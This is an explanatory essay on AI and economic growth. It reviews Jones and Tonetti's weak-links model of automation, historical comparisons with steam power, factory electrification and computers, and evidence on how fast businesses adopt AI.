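Official statistics cover output, wages and capital, but nobody has recorded when machines took over each task. The economists therefore asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks in each industry and estimate how automated each one was at various dates. By these estimates, machines did 33 per cent of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023.

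According to the model, replacing a worker with a machine adds nothing to productivity at the moment of the switch, because firms switch when the two cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have. The estimates imply that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs.

Jones and Tonetti then asked what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast but had never taken over any task that people still did in 1950. They found that at least 87 per cent of the growth in total factor productivity would have disappeared, or about 1 of the 1.2 percentage points a year. The tasks already automated in 1950 would have become so cheap that almost no income would have gone to them, as in the table above.

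This result supports premise 3 but weakens the argument built on it. If machines had only got better at the tasks they already did in 1950, seventy years of improvement would have achieved little, so the gains from refinement do run out unless machines take on more tasks. But that means most past growth came from giving machines work that only people had done before, and people who expect an explosion think AI will do this much faster.

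The 87 per cent estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. With an elasticity of 0.1 instead of 0.3, it falls to 57 per cent. If tasks were automated half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the machines' advantage over people would drop from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the result would almost disappear. In a January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results and warned that the numbers would change. In the March version, which is the one described here, the estimated advantage of machines across the industries studied had fallen from at least 5 points to at least 3.

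### An explosion that takes decades

The paper's model of the future contains a feedback loop. New ideas make machines more productive, so machines take over more tasks and output rises. Part of the extra output pays for research, which produces more ideas. Jones and Tonetti ran the model at two speeds.

In the slow case, AI continues the automation of the past seventy years. Growth in income per person rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. In 2060, people are 13 per cent richer than if growth had stayed at 2 per cent.

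In the fast case, machines in every industry improve as quickly as they have in computer manufacturing, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2 per cent, so it is a thought experiment, not a forecast. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, when the model stops being realistic. Slides that Jones presented in May show a revised fast case in which growth reaches 13 per cent.

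In this model, weak links delay an explosion in income, but they prevent one only if some of them are permanent. In the fast case, income explodes once machines have taken over the last weak links. If people must always do 3 per cent of the tasks, income stays finite, and growth eventually falls to about half a per cent a year, the rate at which people are assumed to get better at their work.

The strength of the loop, which the paper calls Φ, works like the exponent *r* in the equation for self-improving AI. Above 1, growth explodes even with a constant population. Φ is about 2.06 in the fast case and 0.95 in the slow one. Below 1, growth per person moves towards a steady rate of

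*Φ · n / (1 − Φ)*

where *n* is population growth. With *n* at 1 per cent, the slow case is heading for growth of 19 per cent a year, but the approach takes so long that little of it shows by 2075.

A small change in the data could push the slow case over the threshold. The paper gives a rough formula, in which *x* is the percentage of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year:

*Φ ≈ (0.5 + 1.43x) / 3*

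ChatGPT's estimates put *x* at 1.7, which makes Φ about 0.98. If *x* were 1.75, Φ would reach 1. Nobody can measure seventy years of automation that precisely, so we cannot tell from the evidence whether past trends eventually lead to an explosion. The evidence is more useful for predicting the next few decades, because an explosion with Φ barely above 1 would still start very slowly. Jones and Tonetti ran the slow case with three different endings: machines take over every task, people always keep 3 per cent, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. The three paths are indistinguishable for the first 75 years.

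In his May slides, Jones still expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He points out that weak links slow the benefits of AI without slowing the harms. Building an economy requires thousands of tasks to go right, but someone who used AI to break into the financial system could do enormous damage by attacking a single link. An abrupt change could therefore take the form of a disaster, even if the economy were growing by 2 per cent a year.

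### Disputes about the pace

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) accepts the paper as an account of past growth but doubts that it should change the minds of people who expect AI to speed up growth. He was responding to the January draft, in which output in 2040 was 4 per cent above its old trend, but most of his objections apply equally to the March version.

One objection is that new ideas in the model help with all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would aim their research at whatever is holding them back. The model partly allows for this, because machines become the cheaper choice for more tasks as wages rise. But it does not let anyone direct research at a particular bottleneck. If electrical work became the main obstacle to growth, nobody in the model could shift research spending from spreadsheets to robot electricians.

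Coey also questions the assumption that a machine either takes over a task or leaves it untouched. If a nurse with an AI assistant can look after more patients, AI is raising productivity on a task that still needs a person. The US Census Bureau's survey supports him, since most firms using AI said that it only helped with existing tasks. Faster progress on the tasks that people keep would ease the limit on growth in every version of the model.

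His other proposals would change the feedback itself. AI might help scientists find promising ideas and combine earlier work, which could make research more productive than it was in the decades the paper's numbers come from. The economy could also invest in a stock of "digital workers", as it does in machines. In the paper's terms, a digital worker is a machine, so this would not remove the weak links, but it could make machines take over tasks much faster. The model also has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, the mechanism behind premise 6. Coey admits that suggesting these additions is far easier than modelling them.

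### An economy that does not need workers

In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor accepts that human weak links hold growth back but expects them to disappear soon. He predicts that robots will do general physical work about as well as a typical person by around 2030, and that the economy will be growing at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. He estimates that the slow case in Jones's paper puts such robots in the 2040s or later, and thinks this accounts for nearly all of their disagreement.

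The arithmetic of an economy without workers shows why the date matters so much. If machines could do everything, output would be

*Y = B · K*

where *K* is the amount of capital and *B* is how much each unit of it produces. In the settings that Jones and Tonetti use, the economy's capital is worth 2.5 years of output. The economy invests 20 per cent of its output each year and loses 5 per cent of its capital to wear and tear. Capital therefore grows by 20/2.5 − 5 = 3 per cent a year. If machines became twice as productive, the same rate of investment would make capital grow by 11 per cent a year, and if they became four times as productive, by 27 per cent. Today, extra machines soon run short of people to work with them. Without that limit, every improvement in the machines would raise the growth rate permanently.

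Something other than labour would eventually run short. Bayesian Investor expects energy to be among the main limits after 2030, and Conversable Economist notes that AI cannot create land or natural resources. These limits might still allow much faster growth than human labour does, since an economy can build power stations far faster than it can raise and train people. But the elasticity of substitution would still matter, because a shortage of energy would slow growth in the same way as a shortage of workers.

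The case for robots by 2030 is weak. Bayesian Investor argues from METR's time horizon and similar benchmarks that rapid progress on mental tasks will carry over to physical ones. But we can't tell from benchmarks of computer work how soon a robot will be able to rewire an old building. On the other side, Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show whether recent AI has broken the old trend.

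### Tasks that people can do without

An economy can also get past a weak link by dropping the task. Taxi companies never had to automate feeding and stabling cab horses, because cars made that work unnecessary. A model that treated feeding horses as an essential task in 1900 would have wrongly predicted a bottleneck.

Jones and Tonetti avoid this mistake by defining tasks broadly. In their model, tilling the soil by hand, with an ox and with a satellite-guided tractor are three ways of doing one task. A car would be a new way of carrying passengers. They also considered a version in which inventors create new kinds of goods, and report that it gave many of the same predictions but was much more complicated. The broad definition works as long as some broad need, such as transport or care, continues. But it makes the elasticity hard to determine, since people have more ways to work around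 a missing task when the need is broad than when it is narrow.

Jones and Tonetti list tasks that seem likely to need people for at least several decades, including helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, running a kindergarten class and playing professional sport. Bayesian Investor replies that growth does not require automating all of these tasks, since robots could build factories, mines and more robots even if football still needed human players.

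Whether that would count as explosive growth depends on what is measured. The number of factories could double every year while people spent most of their income on nurses, teachers and football tickets. Cheap factory goods would then have little weight in measured output, as Baumol's cost disease predicts, and official growth might stay modest, even though anyone living near the new factories would see an abrupt change. Measured output can also understate gains. Conversable Economist points out that research with AI might give people many more years of healthy life, which could matter more to them than the research's effect on economic growth.

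### How the last tasks might go

The final weak links matter so much in these models that the pace at which machines have taken over human tasks is important. By ChatGPT's estimates, people did 67 per cent of the tasks in American business in 1950, 45 per cent in 1975, 28 per cent in 2000 and 19 per cent in 2023. Machines took over fewer tasks in each successive period, but in every period they took over between 1.6 and 1.9 per cent of the remaining human tasks a year.

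If that proportion stays the same, people will still do about 8 per cent of the tasks in 2075, and that share will never reach zero. If machines instead took over one percentage point of all tasks every year, slightly faster than between 1950 and 1975, people would have none left by about 2042. The first pattern fits the past much better, as one would expect if firms automate the easy tasks first.

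AI could change the pattern because it learns from being used. When a delivery robot fails on a staircase, engineers can use the record of that failure to train the next version. Better robots get more work, which produces more records. *Data-Driven Automation* (2025), by Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Bryant Xia, presents one of several recent models in which the pace of automation is not fixed in advance.

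Such a loop could eventually automate every task if what AI learns from common tasks also helps with rare ones. It would slow down if people seldom record the remaining tasks, such as caring for a dementia patient overnight or negotiating a delicate business deal. More data also does not always help, as Luo and colleagues found with the records of their cooling plants.

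## What steam, electricity and computers show

Premise 5 of the optimisation view is that earlier general-purpose technologies brought gradual change, mainly by improving existing processes. The history of steam, electricity and computers is good evidence that change was gradual, but much weaker evidence that the gains came from improving existing processes.

### The marks of a general-purpose technology

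In *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg proposed three marks of a general-purpose technology. Many industries use such a technology, it has a lot of room for improvement, and it makes research more productive in the industries that use it. When electric motors improved, for example, engineers could design better factories around them.

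AI most clearly meets the criterion of improvement, since agents now complete programming tasks that take a person a working day. Its use is also broad, although the US Census Bureau found that production and distribution were among the least common uses. The proteins that GPT-6 designed are an early sign that AI can help other industries invent, but it is too soon to see many products.

We can infer little about how large or fast a technology's effects will be from its meeting the definition of a general purpose technology. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, note that other economists' lists of such technologies run from the waterwheel to the laser and even include the factory system. They doubt that there have been so many separate revolutions.

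### Steam's slow start

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but in 1830 water still supplied as much power in Britain as steam did. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) estimates how much steam added to growth in output per worker, counting both the extra steam power available to each worker and the fall in the cost of that power.

The cost part of the estimate works like Hulten's rule applied to the past. In 1900 prices, one horsepower cost £7.90 a year in 1870 and £4.00 in 1910. With about 9.7 million horsepower in use, the saving was 1.84 per cent of Britain's output, or about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year over the 40 years.

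The table shows Crafts's full estimates, in percentage points of growth a year.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Over the 150 years, these contributions together raised output per worker by about 23 per cent, nearly all of it after 1830. The published version of the paper, Crafts (2004), puts steam's peak effect about a hundred years after Watt's invention.

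Early engines burned too much coal to be worth using in most places. Engines before Watt's burned 30 pounds of coal to do work that his did with 12.5. The same work took about 5 pounds in the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century and 2 pounds in the early twentieth. High-pressure engines required better boilers and did not become economical for textile mills until the 1840s.

Steam engines improved through refinement, but railways were a new form of transport rather than a refined version of the pumps and mill engines of 1800. Railways account for four-fifths of steam's contribution between 1830 and 1850, and two-thirds of it at its peak.

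Crafts left out of his figures the inventions that steam prompted in other industries. He thinks they hardly mattered before 1850, because inventors first developed the main textile machines for other sources of power. After 1850, better engines and steamships probably helped industrial cities and trade to grow, so his figures for that period may be too low.

Factories also owed much of their success to changes other than powered machinery, such as dividing work among specialised workers and producing in large volumes. *Mechanization Takes Command?* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2022) uses an 1899 American government report that recorded how long production tasks took by hand and by machine. It finds that powered machinery explained only a quarter to a third of the factories' productivity advantage.

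### Electric motors in factories built for steam

In the 1880s, a typical American factory had one large steam engine or waterwheel. It turned a metal shaft along the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power from the shaft to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the drawbacks: the shaft turned all day no matter how few machines were in use, a breakdown could stop the whole factory, and machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shaft.

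Manufacturers probably first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883. To begin with, they replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. In textile mills, one large motor often drove more than a thousand looms.

From the 1890s, some factories divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft. One group could stop while the others kept working, and the factory typically burned 20 to 25 per cent less coal. But energy made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs, so the saving cut total costs by less than 1 per cent.

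The large gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor. Without shafts, they could arrange the machines in the order of the work, so materials no longer travelled back and forth. Cranes could move through the space where the belts had been, the lighting was better, and machines ran at steadier speeds.

In 1901 the engineering professor F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers who had switched to electric drive. Many said output had risen by 20 or 30 per cent, or more, with the same floor space, machinery and workers. A 25 per cent rise of this kind cuts the cost of labour and equipment per item by a fifth. The figures are manufacturers' own estimates, and those with disappointing results may have been less eager to report them. But the superintendent of a locomotive works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as his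 shafts and belts.

This change took decades. Machine tool makers had to redesign their products to carry motors, and most factories had no cheap electricity until the power companies expanded in the 1910s. In 1926, a General Electric engineer still recommended group motors for many uses.

The next table uses figures from Devine's earlier report, *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (1982). The last two columns show the change over the previous ten years.

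| Year | Electric motors' share of power for machinery | Output per hour of work | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 5% | +15% | −10% |
| 1909 | 25% | +14% | −15% |
| 1919 | 53% | +12% | −18% |
| 1929 | 78% | +72% | +52% |

Between 1899 and 1919, electric motors' share of factory power rose from a twentieth to more than half, yet productivity grew no faster than before. Growth sped up in the 1920s, when a separate motor for each machine became the norm. David and Wright calculate that total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by more than 5 per cent a year in that decade, after about thirty years below 1 per cent. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, so a few inventions in particular industries cannot explain it.

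Electricity was not the only cause. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. David and Wright argue that employers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers for longer, which suited the new factories. Large companies were also getting better at coordinating production. In five years, Ford cut the time it took to turn ore in the mine into a finished car from 14 days to 3.4. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) reports that earlier studies attributed between a quarter and a half of the decade's productivity growth in manufacturing to electrification.

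### Evidence from individual factories

National totals cannot show whether the factories that installed motors were the ones that became more productive. Damron tested this with records from North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, including 714 cotton mills. The share of mills using electricity rose from 5 to 83 per cent over the period. Successful mills could more easily afford motors, so Damron compared each mill before and after it electrified. He found that factories that electrified became more productive and produced more than those that did not.

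The extra machinery and energy in these factories explain little of the rise in output per worker. Damron also found no sign that they had switched to better products or added night shifts. Reorganisation is therefore a likely explanation, although the records do not show how the factories arranged their machines.

Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, challenge the idea that electricity's productivity gains had to take decades. They compared industries that needed a lot of power with industries that needed little, in counties near early hydroelectric plants and farther away. Within 70 kilometres of a plant, output per worker in the power-intensive industries was already growing faster by 1900. Changes in equipment and in the mix of jobs followed within about ten years. When they compared industries without considering location, they found the familiar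 long delay.

Their results suggest that many factories delayed electrifying because electricity was expensive, not because they were slowly learning how to use it. Damron's evidence partly supports this, since factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to electrify. But his evidence also points to obstacles that cheap power alone would not have removed. Factories with waterwheels were slower to switch than those with steam engines, probably because their owners had invested heavily in water power. Corporations electrified more often than partnerships or individual owners, who may have found it harder to borrow.

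### Slow change, but not just refinement

People who expect AI to have gradual effects often cite the electric factory. *AI as Normal Technology* uses it to argue that new technologies spread slowly because organisations and business models have to change. If so, the example suggests that premise 2, that most use of AI refines existing work, is a poor guide to where the gains will come from. Manufacturers who replaced a steam engine with a motor and changed nothing else were optimising an existing process, and they usually gained little, while the large gains came from redesigning the process.

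A defender of the optimisation view could reply that the redesigned factories still made the same products. Damron found that electrified factories did not upgrade their products, which supports this reply. But if "optimisation" includes rebuilding a factory around a new technology, premise 3 loses its support. Its limits hold only while the process stays the same, so nobody in 1900 could have calculated the gains of the 1920s from the cost of coal.

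### Computers and the Solow paradox

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The puzzle became known as the Solow paradox. In *Computer and Dynamo*, Paul David used the history of electricity to answer it, arguing that an economy may need a long time to reorganise around a new technology.

Computers were less common than Solow's remark implied. According to David and Wright, computing equipment provided less than 2 per cent of the services American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, and about 18 per cent by 1992. They estimate that by the late 1980s, computers had spread about as far through the economy as electricity had through factories at the start of the twentieth century.

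Growth sped up in the late 1990s. The table gives estimates by Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, which Crafts reproduces, for American business outside farming, in percentage points a year.

| | 1974–1990 | 1991–1995 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in labour productivity | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |
| Part from greater use of information technology | 0.41 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| Part from making that technology more efficiently | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.77 |

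Between the early and late 1990s, growth rose by 0.89 percentage points and information technology's contribution to it rose by 0.92, enough to account for the whole acceleration. More than two-fifths of that contribution came from the companies that made the equipment rather than those that used it.

Crafts thinks the real puzzle is why people expected so much from computers so soon. He had already argued in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (2001) that their contribution was relatively large before 1995. Information technology added 0.68 points a year in 1974–1990, compared with 0.38 for steam at its peak. Part of the gap comes from how American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, but correcting for this would remove only about 0.2 points.

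The surge ended in the mid-2000s, when American productivity growth slowed again even though computers kept improving. Gordon and Ryu (2026), in *Does the Import Invasion Explain the Disappearance of Productivity Growth*, report that manufacturing productivity grew by 3.3 per cent a year from 1987 to 2010 but fell by 0.3 per cent a year from 2010 to 2023. They trace the decline to 2000, when factory output stopped growing, and attribute it to imports that closed American plants. If they are right, the stagnation in factories does not prove that businesses had run out of useful things to do with computers.

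Electricity's effects lasted longer. David and Wright think the productivity surge of the 1920s in many ways began an era of high growth that continued into the 1970s. So even if AI causes a productivity surge, we cannot tell from these cases whether it would last ten years or fifty.

### Growth of 2 per cent for 150 years

American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1870, as Conversable Economist shows with a graph from Jones's essay. At that rate, income grows nearly 20-fold in 150 years. Americans have adopted electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics, computers and the internet since 1870, but none of them had a lasting effect on the growth rate.

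This is probably the best historical evidence for the optimisation view. People expected several of these technologies to transform the economy, and they did, but growth continued at the old rate. If AI at its peak added 1.8 percentage points a year to growth, as information technology did in the late 1990s, growth would still be very far below the explosive rate of 30 per cent.

The inventions could have had a large effect even though growth stayed steady. In his May slides, Jones suggests that they may have kept growth from slowing. If each technology eventually stops driving growth, as Coyle argues, an economy may need new ones just to keep growing at the same rate. If growth without the great inventions since 1870 had averaged 1 per cent a year, income would have risen about four and a half times instead of nearly 20 times. The inventions would then account for more than three-quarters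 of today's income, even though they never raised the growth rate above 2 per cent.

On this view, AI might be the next invention that keeps growth at 2 per cent for a while longer. Jones calls the idea pessimistic but possible. It leads to the same growth forecast as the view that new technologies make little difference, but it implies that growth would slow without AI.

Neither view explains why new inventions should arrive at just the right pace to keep growth at 2 per cent. Without such an explanation, the trend might be a coincidence, and AI could end it by raising or lowering growth. Averages over 150 years also hide large changes in parts of the economy, such as the upheaval factory workers lived through in the 1920s. In that decade, total factor productivity rose by 76 per cent in manufacturing but by only 22 per cent in the private economy as a whole and 14 per cent in farming.

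### A comparison that starts in 1760

If the record starts before the Industrial Revolution, however, it shows growth speeding up. Crafts estimates that the British economy grew by 0.6 per cent a year in 1760–1780, 1.7 per cent in 1780–1831 and 2.4 per cent in 1831–1873. Output doubles in about 116 years at the first rate and 29 years at the last. Kremer's estimates, which go back thousands of years, show population growth speeding up too.

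Growth rates can rise and stay higher for generations, though someone who looked only at the United States since 1870 might think this impossible. About 0.75 points of the 1.8-point rise in Britain's growth rate came from total factor productivity, and the rest from more workers and more capital. Steam explains only a small part of the rise, contributing at most 0.38 points a year. The cause was a collection of inventions and new ways of organising work.

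The British case gives less support to the idea of an abrupt singularity, because the growth rate took most of a century to quadruple. If AI raised world growth by the same factor, from about 3 to 12 per cent a year, the economy would double roughly every six years. That would be far outside modern experience but still well below explosive growth. How much growth seems possible therefore depends heavily on the period chosen, but both periods suggest that the change would take decades.

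### How AI differs from earlier technologies

David and Wright warn against using such comparisons as forecasts. They found that between 1899 and 1914, electric motors for individual machines and groups of machines spread at almost exactly the same rate as computers did later. But they think such similarities are more likely to be coincidences than signs of shared causes. How a technology spreads also depends on later decisions by companies and governments.

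The length of the delay depends on the starting date. Crafts puts it at about 80 years for steam, counting from Watt's engine, and 40 for electricity. Counting from Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 would make steam's delay nearly 140 years. For AI, the count could start with the first research programmes in the 1950s or with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. The halving from steam to electricity in Crafts's figures is therefore a weak basis for predicting a 20-year delay for AI.

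AI can also help with invention, which limits what we can learn from the older cases. But Jones points out that many earlier technologies automated part of the work of research, for example through better scientific instruments. For decades, engineers have also used computers to design better chips, and American growth stayed on its old trend. This precedent supports the optimisation view, because it shows that a technology can help to improve itself without transforming the whole economy.

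But people still had to come up with most of the ideas. In 2026, one of Anthropic's models found the core of a new algorithm for 3-SAT without human input, which no steam engine, motor or earlier computer could have done. So history cannot settle premise 6, that AI's help with AI research does not overturn the rest of the argument.

Another difference is that AI reaches its users over existing networks. A factory owner in 1905 might have had to wait years for a power line, and then replace equipment that still worked. An office can subscribe to an AI system today and keep its computers. If Fiszbein and colleagues are right that the lack of cheap power caused much of the delay in electrification, AI could spread considerably faster. Supply is still limited, though, because AI companies have to build data centres and find electricity for them.

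AI may also help with its own installation. Motors did not raise productivity automatically, so in 1905 the power company Detroit Edison began lending them to manufacturers and sending engineers to install them free of charge. An AI agent can do some of the equivalent work itself, such as writing the software that connects it to a company's old systems. It might also suggest how to reorganise the company.

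Firms can take a long time to find out how to organise work around a new technology. Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer studied French cotton spinning in *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth* (2020). Spinning moved from workers' homes into factories when machines arrived. Early builders seem to have chosen a mill's shape and number of floors almost at random. Designs became much more alike as knowledge spread, and the mills' productivity rose by 82 per cent between 1806 and 1840, after they had adopted the machines.

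Productivity also rose by 68 per cent in metalworking and 33 per cent in papermaking, where production had taken place in plants for centuries, so not all of the gain in cotton came from better organisation. The clearer evidence that organisation mattered is that the least productive cotton mills disappeared, which did not happen in the other two industries. Most of these mills closed rather than improving, and better-designed new ones replaced them.

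Countries that start later can avoid some of this trial and error. Britain built most of its national power grid only between 1929 and 1933, but by the end of the decade its factories used electricity about as widely as American ones. David and Wright attribute this to Britain's ability to copy methods that American companies had already worked out. Companies that adopt AI later may also benefit from copying others that have learned how to organise work around it.

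## How long adoption takes

Premise 4 of the optimisation view is that adoption takes years. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for it. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because people and institutions can absorb a new technology only so fast. They argue that this would hold even if AI research sped up enormously.

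### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

The essay puts several stages between a better AI model and a changed economy, though forecasts often treat the two as one event. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, explains that the stages also form a loop, because developers need experience from real use to improve the next version.

| Stage | What happens | What slows it |
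|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers find new methods, such as large language models | Some knowledge requires experiments on people, as in drug trials |
| Application | Companies build products | Products must be reliable, and much know-how is unwritten |
| Early use | People and firms try the products | Habits change slowly, and mistakes are costly |
| Adaptation | Organisations, professions and laws change | Many parties have to agree |

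AI can progress much faster in some fields than in others. AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, as better software allowed more driving, which produced better data, but the process took over two decades because every step had to be safe on real roads. In medicine, a tool from the software company Epic for detecting sepsis did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms.

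*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by the AI Futures Project, which expects AI to start improving itself within about ten years, disputes the driving example. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the two decades may show only how much data older AI needed. However, even if a car learned in a week, its developers would still have to prove that it was safe. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the car was no worse, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. At 50,000 miles per car per year, that takes 100 cars 60 years and 10,000 cars about seven months. The length of the delay therefore depends largely on how many cars regulators allow on the road.

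### What "normal" means

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they do not mean minor, as many readers assume. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) described AI as transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution. He and Kapoor also do not expect AI models to stop improving. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, some of them warmed to the pair's essay. In a guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor told these new supporters that they might have misunderstood the essay, because its forecast of slow effects does not depend on models ceasing to improve. They admitted that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title, though too bland to present an alternative to talk of superintelligence.

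Their position on self-improving AI has become more cautious. The 2025 guide says that their thesis holds even if AI learns to improve itself, because the main obstacles lie outside the technology. In a footnote, they concede that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if self-improvement succeeds. By July 2026, Narayanan had made this condition part of the opening argument of his keynote. He said the framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. So even the framework's best-known defender does not use premise 4 to dismiss premise 6.

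In November, Kapoor and colleagues announced a research organisation to study the obstacles to adoption and how to reduce them. For example, they say AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. Most sceptics end their argument there, but Kapoor and colleagues want to know whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could work differently. If such reforms succeed, future delays will be shorter than past ones.

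### Why productivity can fall first

Reorganising a business costs money before it earns any. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve because, on a graph, productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point. Suppose a factory's 100 employees make 100 machines a year. For two years, ten of them work out how to use AI instead of making machines, so output falls to 90 a year. From the third year, the ten return to production, and the new methods let the 100 employees make 112 machines a year.

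| Year | Machines made | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 90 | −10% |
| 2 | 90 | 0% |
| 3 | 112 | +24% |
| 4 | 112 | 0% |

The factory does not recover its lost output until the fourth year. The 24 per cent jump in year 3 also overstates the gain, because half of it is recovery from the dip and productivity has risen only 12 per cent overall. A national surge in productivity after years of weak growth could exaggerate AI's contribution in the same way.

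The dip is partly an accounting problem. The ten employees were producing a better way of working, which is valuable, but the statistics count only machines. A firm's output can also actually fall if a new system disrupts work that used to run smoothly.

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested the J-curve on American manufacturing, using Census Bureau surveys for 2017 and 2021 and performance data up to 2022. Each additional standard deviation of AI use was associated with 1.33 per cent lower total factor productivity. For plants whose decision to adopt AI depended on whether they had the necessary AI skills, the researchers estimated a productivity loss of roughly 44 per cent. They do not treat this estimate as typical, and its size is hard to take at face value because a plant that lost nearly half its productivity would struggle to stay open.

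The researchers found signs of real disruption, as well as an accounting effect, at plants using AI. These plants held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut jobs. Older plants did worst, and about half of their loss came as they abandoned management routines that had worked well. "AI isn't plug-and-play," Kristina McElheran told MIT Sloan.

The upward part of the curve appeared too, most clearly in younger plants, where greater AI use went with about 2 per cent higher growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021. Firms that used more AI also added jobs while manufacturing as a whole lost them. But the growth figures cover only businesses that survived, so they overstate AI's benefits if the worst-hit ones closed. The researchers could not see when each plant had adopted AI, so they could not tell how long the dip lasts. The study also covers only predictive AI in factories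 before ChatGPT, and its findings may not apply to businesses such as a law firm that subscribes to a chatbot and has no production line to disrupt.

### Trying AI and depending on it

In September 2023, 3.7 per cent of American businesses told the Census Bureau that they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. By late 2025 the share was about 10 per cent (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). When the Bureau switched to a broader question, the figure rose to about 18 per cent, a larger increase than in the previous two years.

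The table gives newer figures on the broader question. Those for all firms come from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, and those for firms by size come from Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

| American businesses using AI | Share |
|---|---|
| All, early November 2025 | 17.3% |
| All, late September to early October 2026 | 24.6% |
| 20–49 employees, October 2026 | 23.8% |
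| 250 or more employees, October 2026 | 40.7% |

If the share of American businesses using AI kept rising by the same number of percentage points each year, it would reach half by about the end of 2029.

Other surveys find much wider use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69 per cent of their firms were actively using AI. The Census Bureau counts a two-person shop the same as a large company, which probably explains part of the difference. Counting workers also gives a higher figure than counting firms. According to FindKnowDo's *Federal Reserve Board Tracks U.S. AI Adoption Rates*, about 30 per cent of American financial firms use AI, but 63 per cent of finance workers use generative AI. Big firms adopt AI more often, and some employees may use it without telling their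 employer.

These figures don't show how much anyone relies on AI. The executives in the four-country survey used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, less than 4 per cent of a 40-hour week. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same distinction with an older survey, in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that use took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used one on any given day.

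The AI Futures Project replies that the time people spend using a technology is a poor measure of its importance. People spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, yet it has changed how they shop. Time is an even worse measure for AI agents, since a single instruction can start hours of work that nobody watches. A better test of dependence, which no large survey includes, would be to ask what would happen if the AI stopped working for a week. A firm that uses it to polish emails would hardly notice, while one that had rebuilt its customer service around it might have to close its phone lines.

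Revenue is some guide to adoption, because people don't usually keep paying for a tool they tried but didn't adopt. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that companies that make AI models have grown extremely fast and now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. But software is only about 2 per cent of the American economy, and most firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

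### Better AI and the cost of checking it

Capability has risen much faster than use. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals who were paid to do them. The best agent initially scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its new model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, about twice the score of its Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

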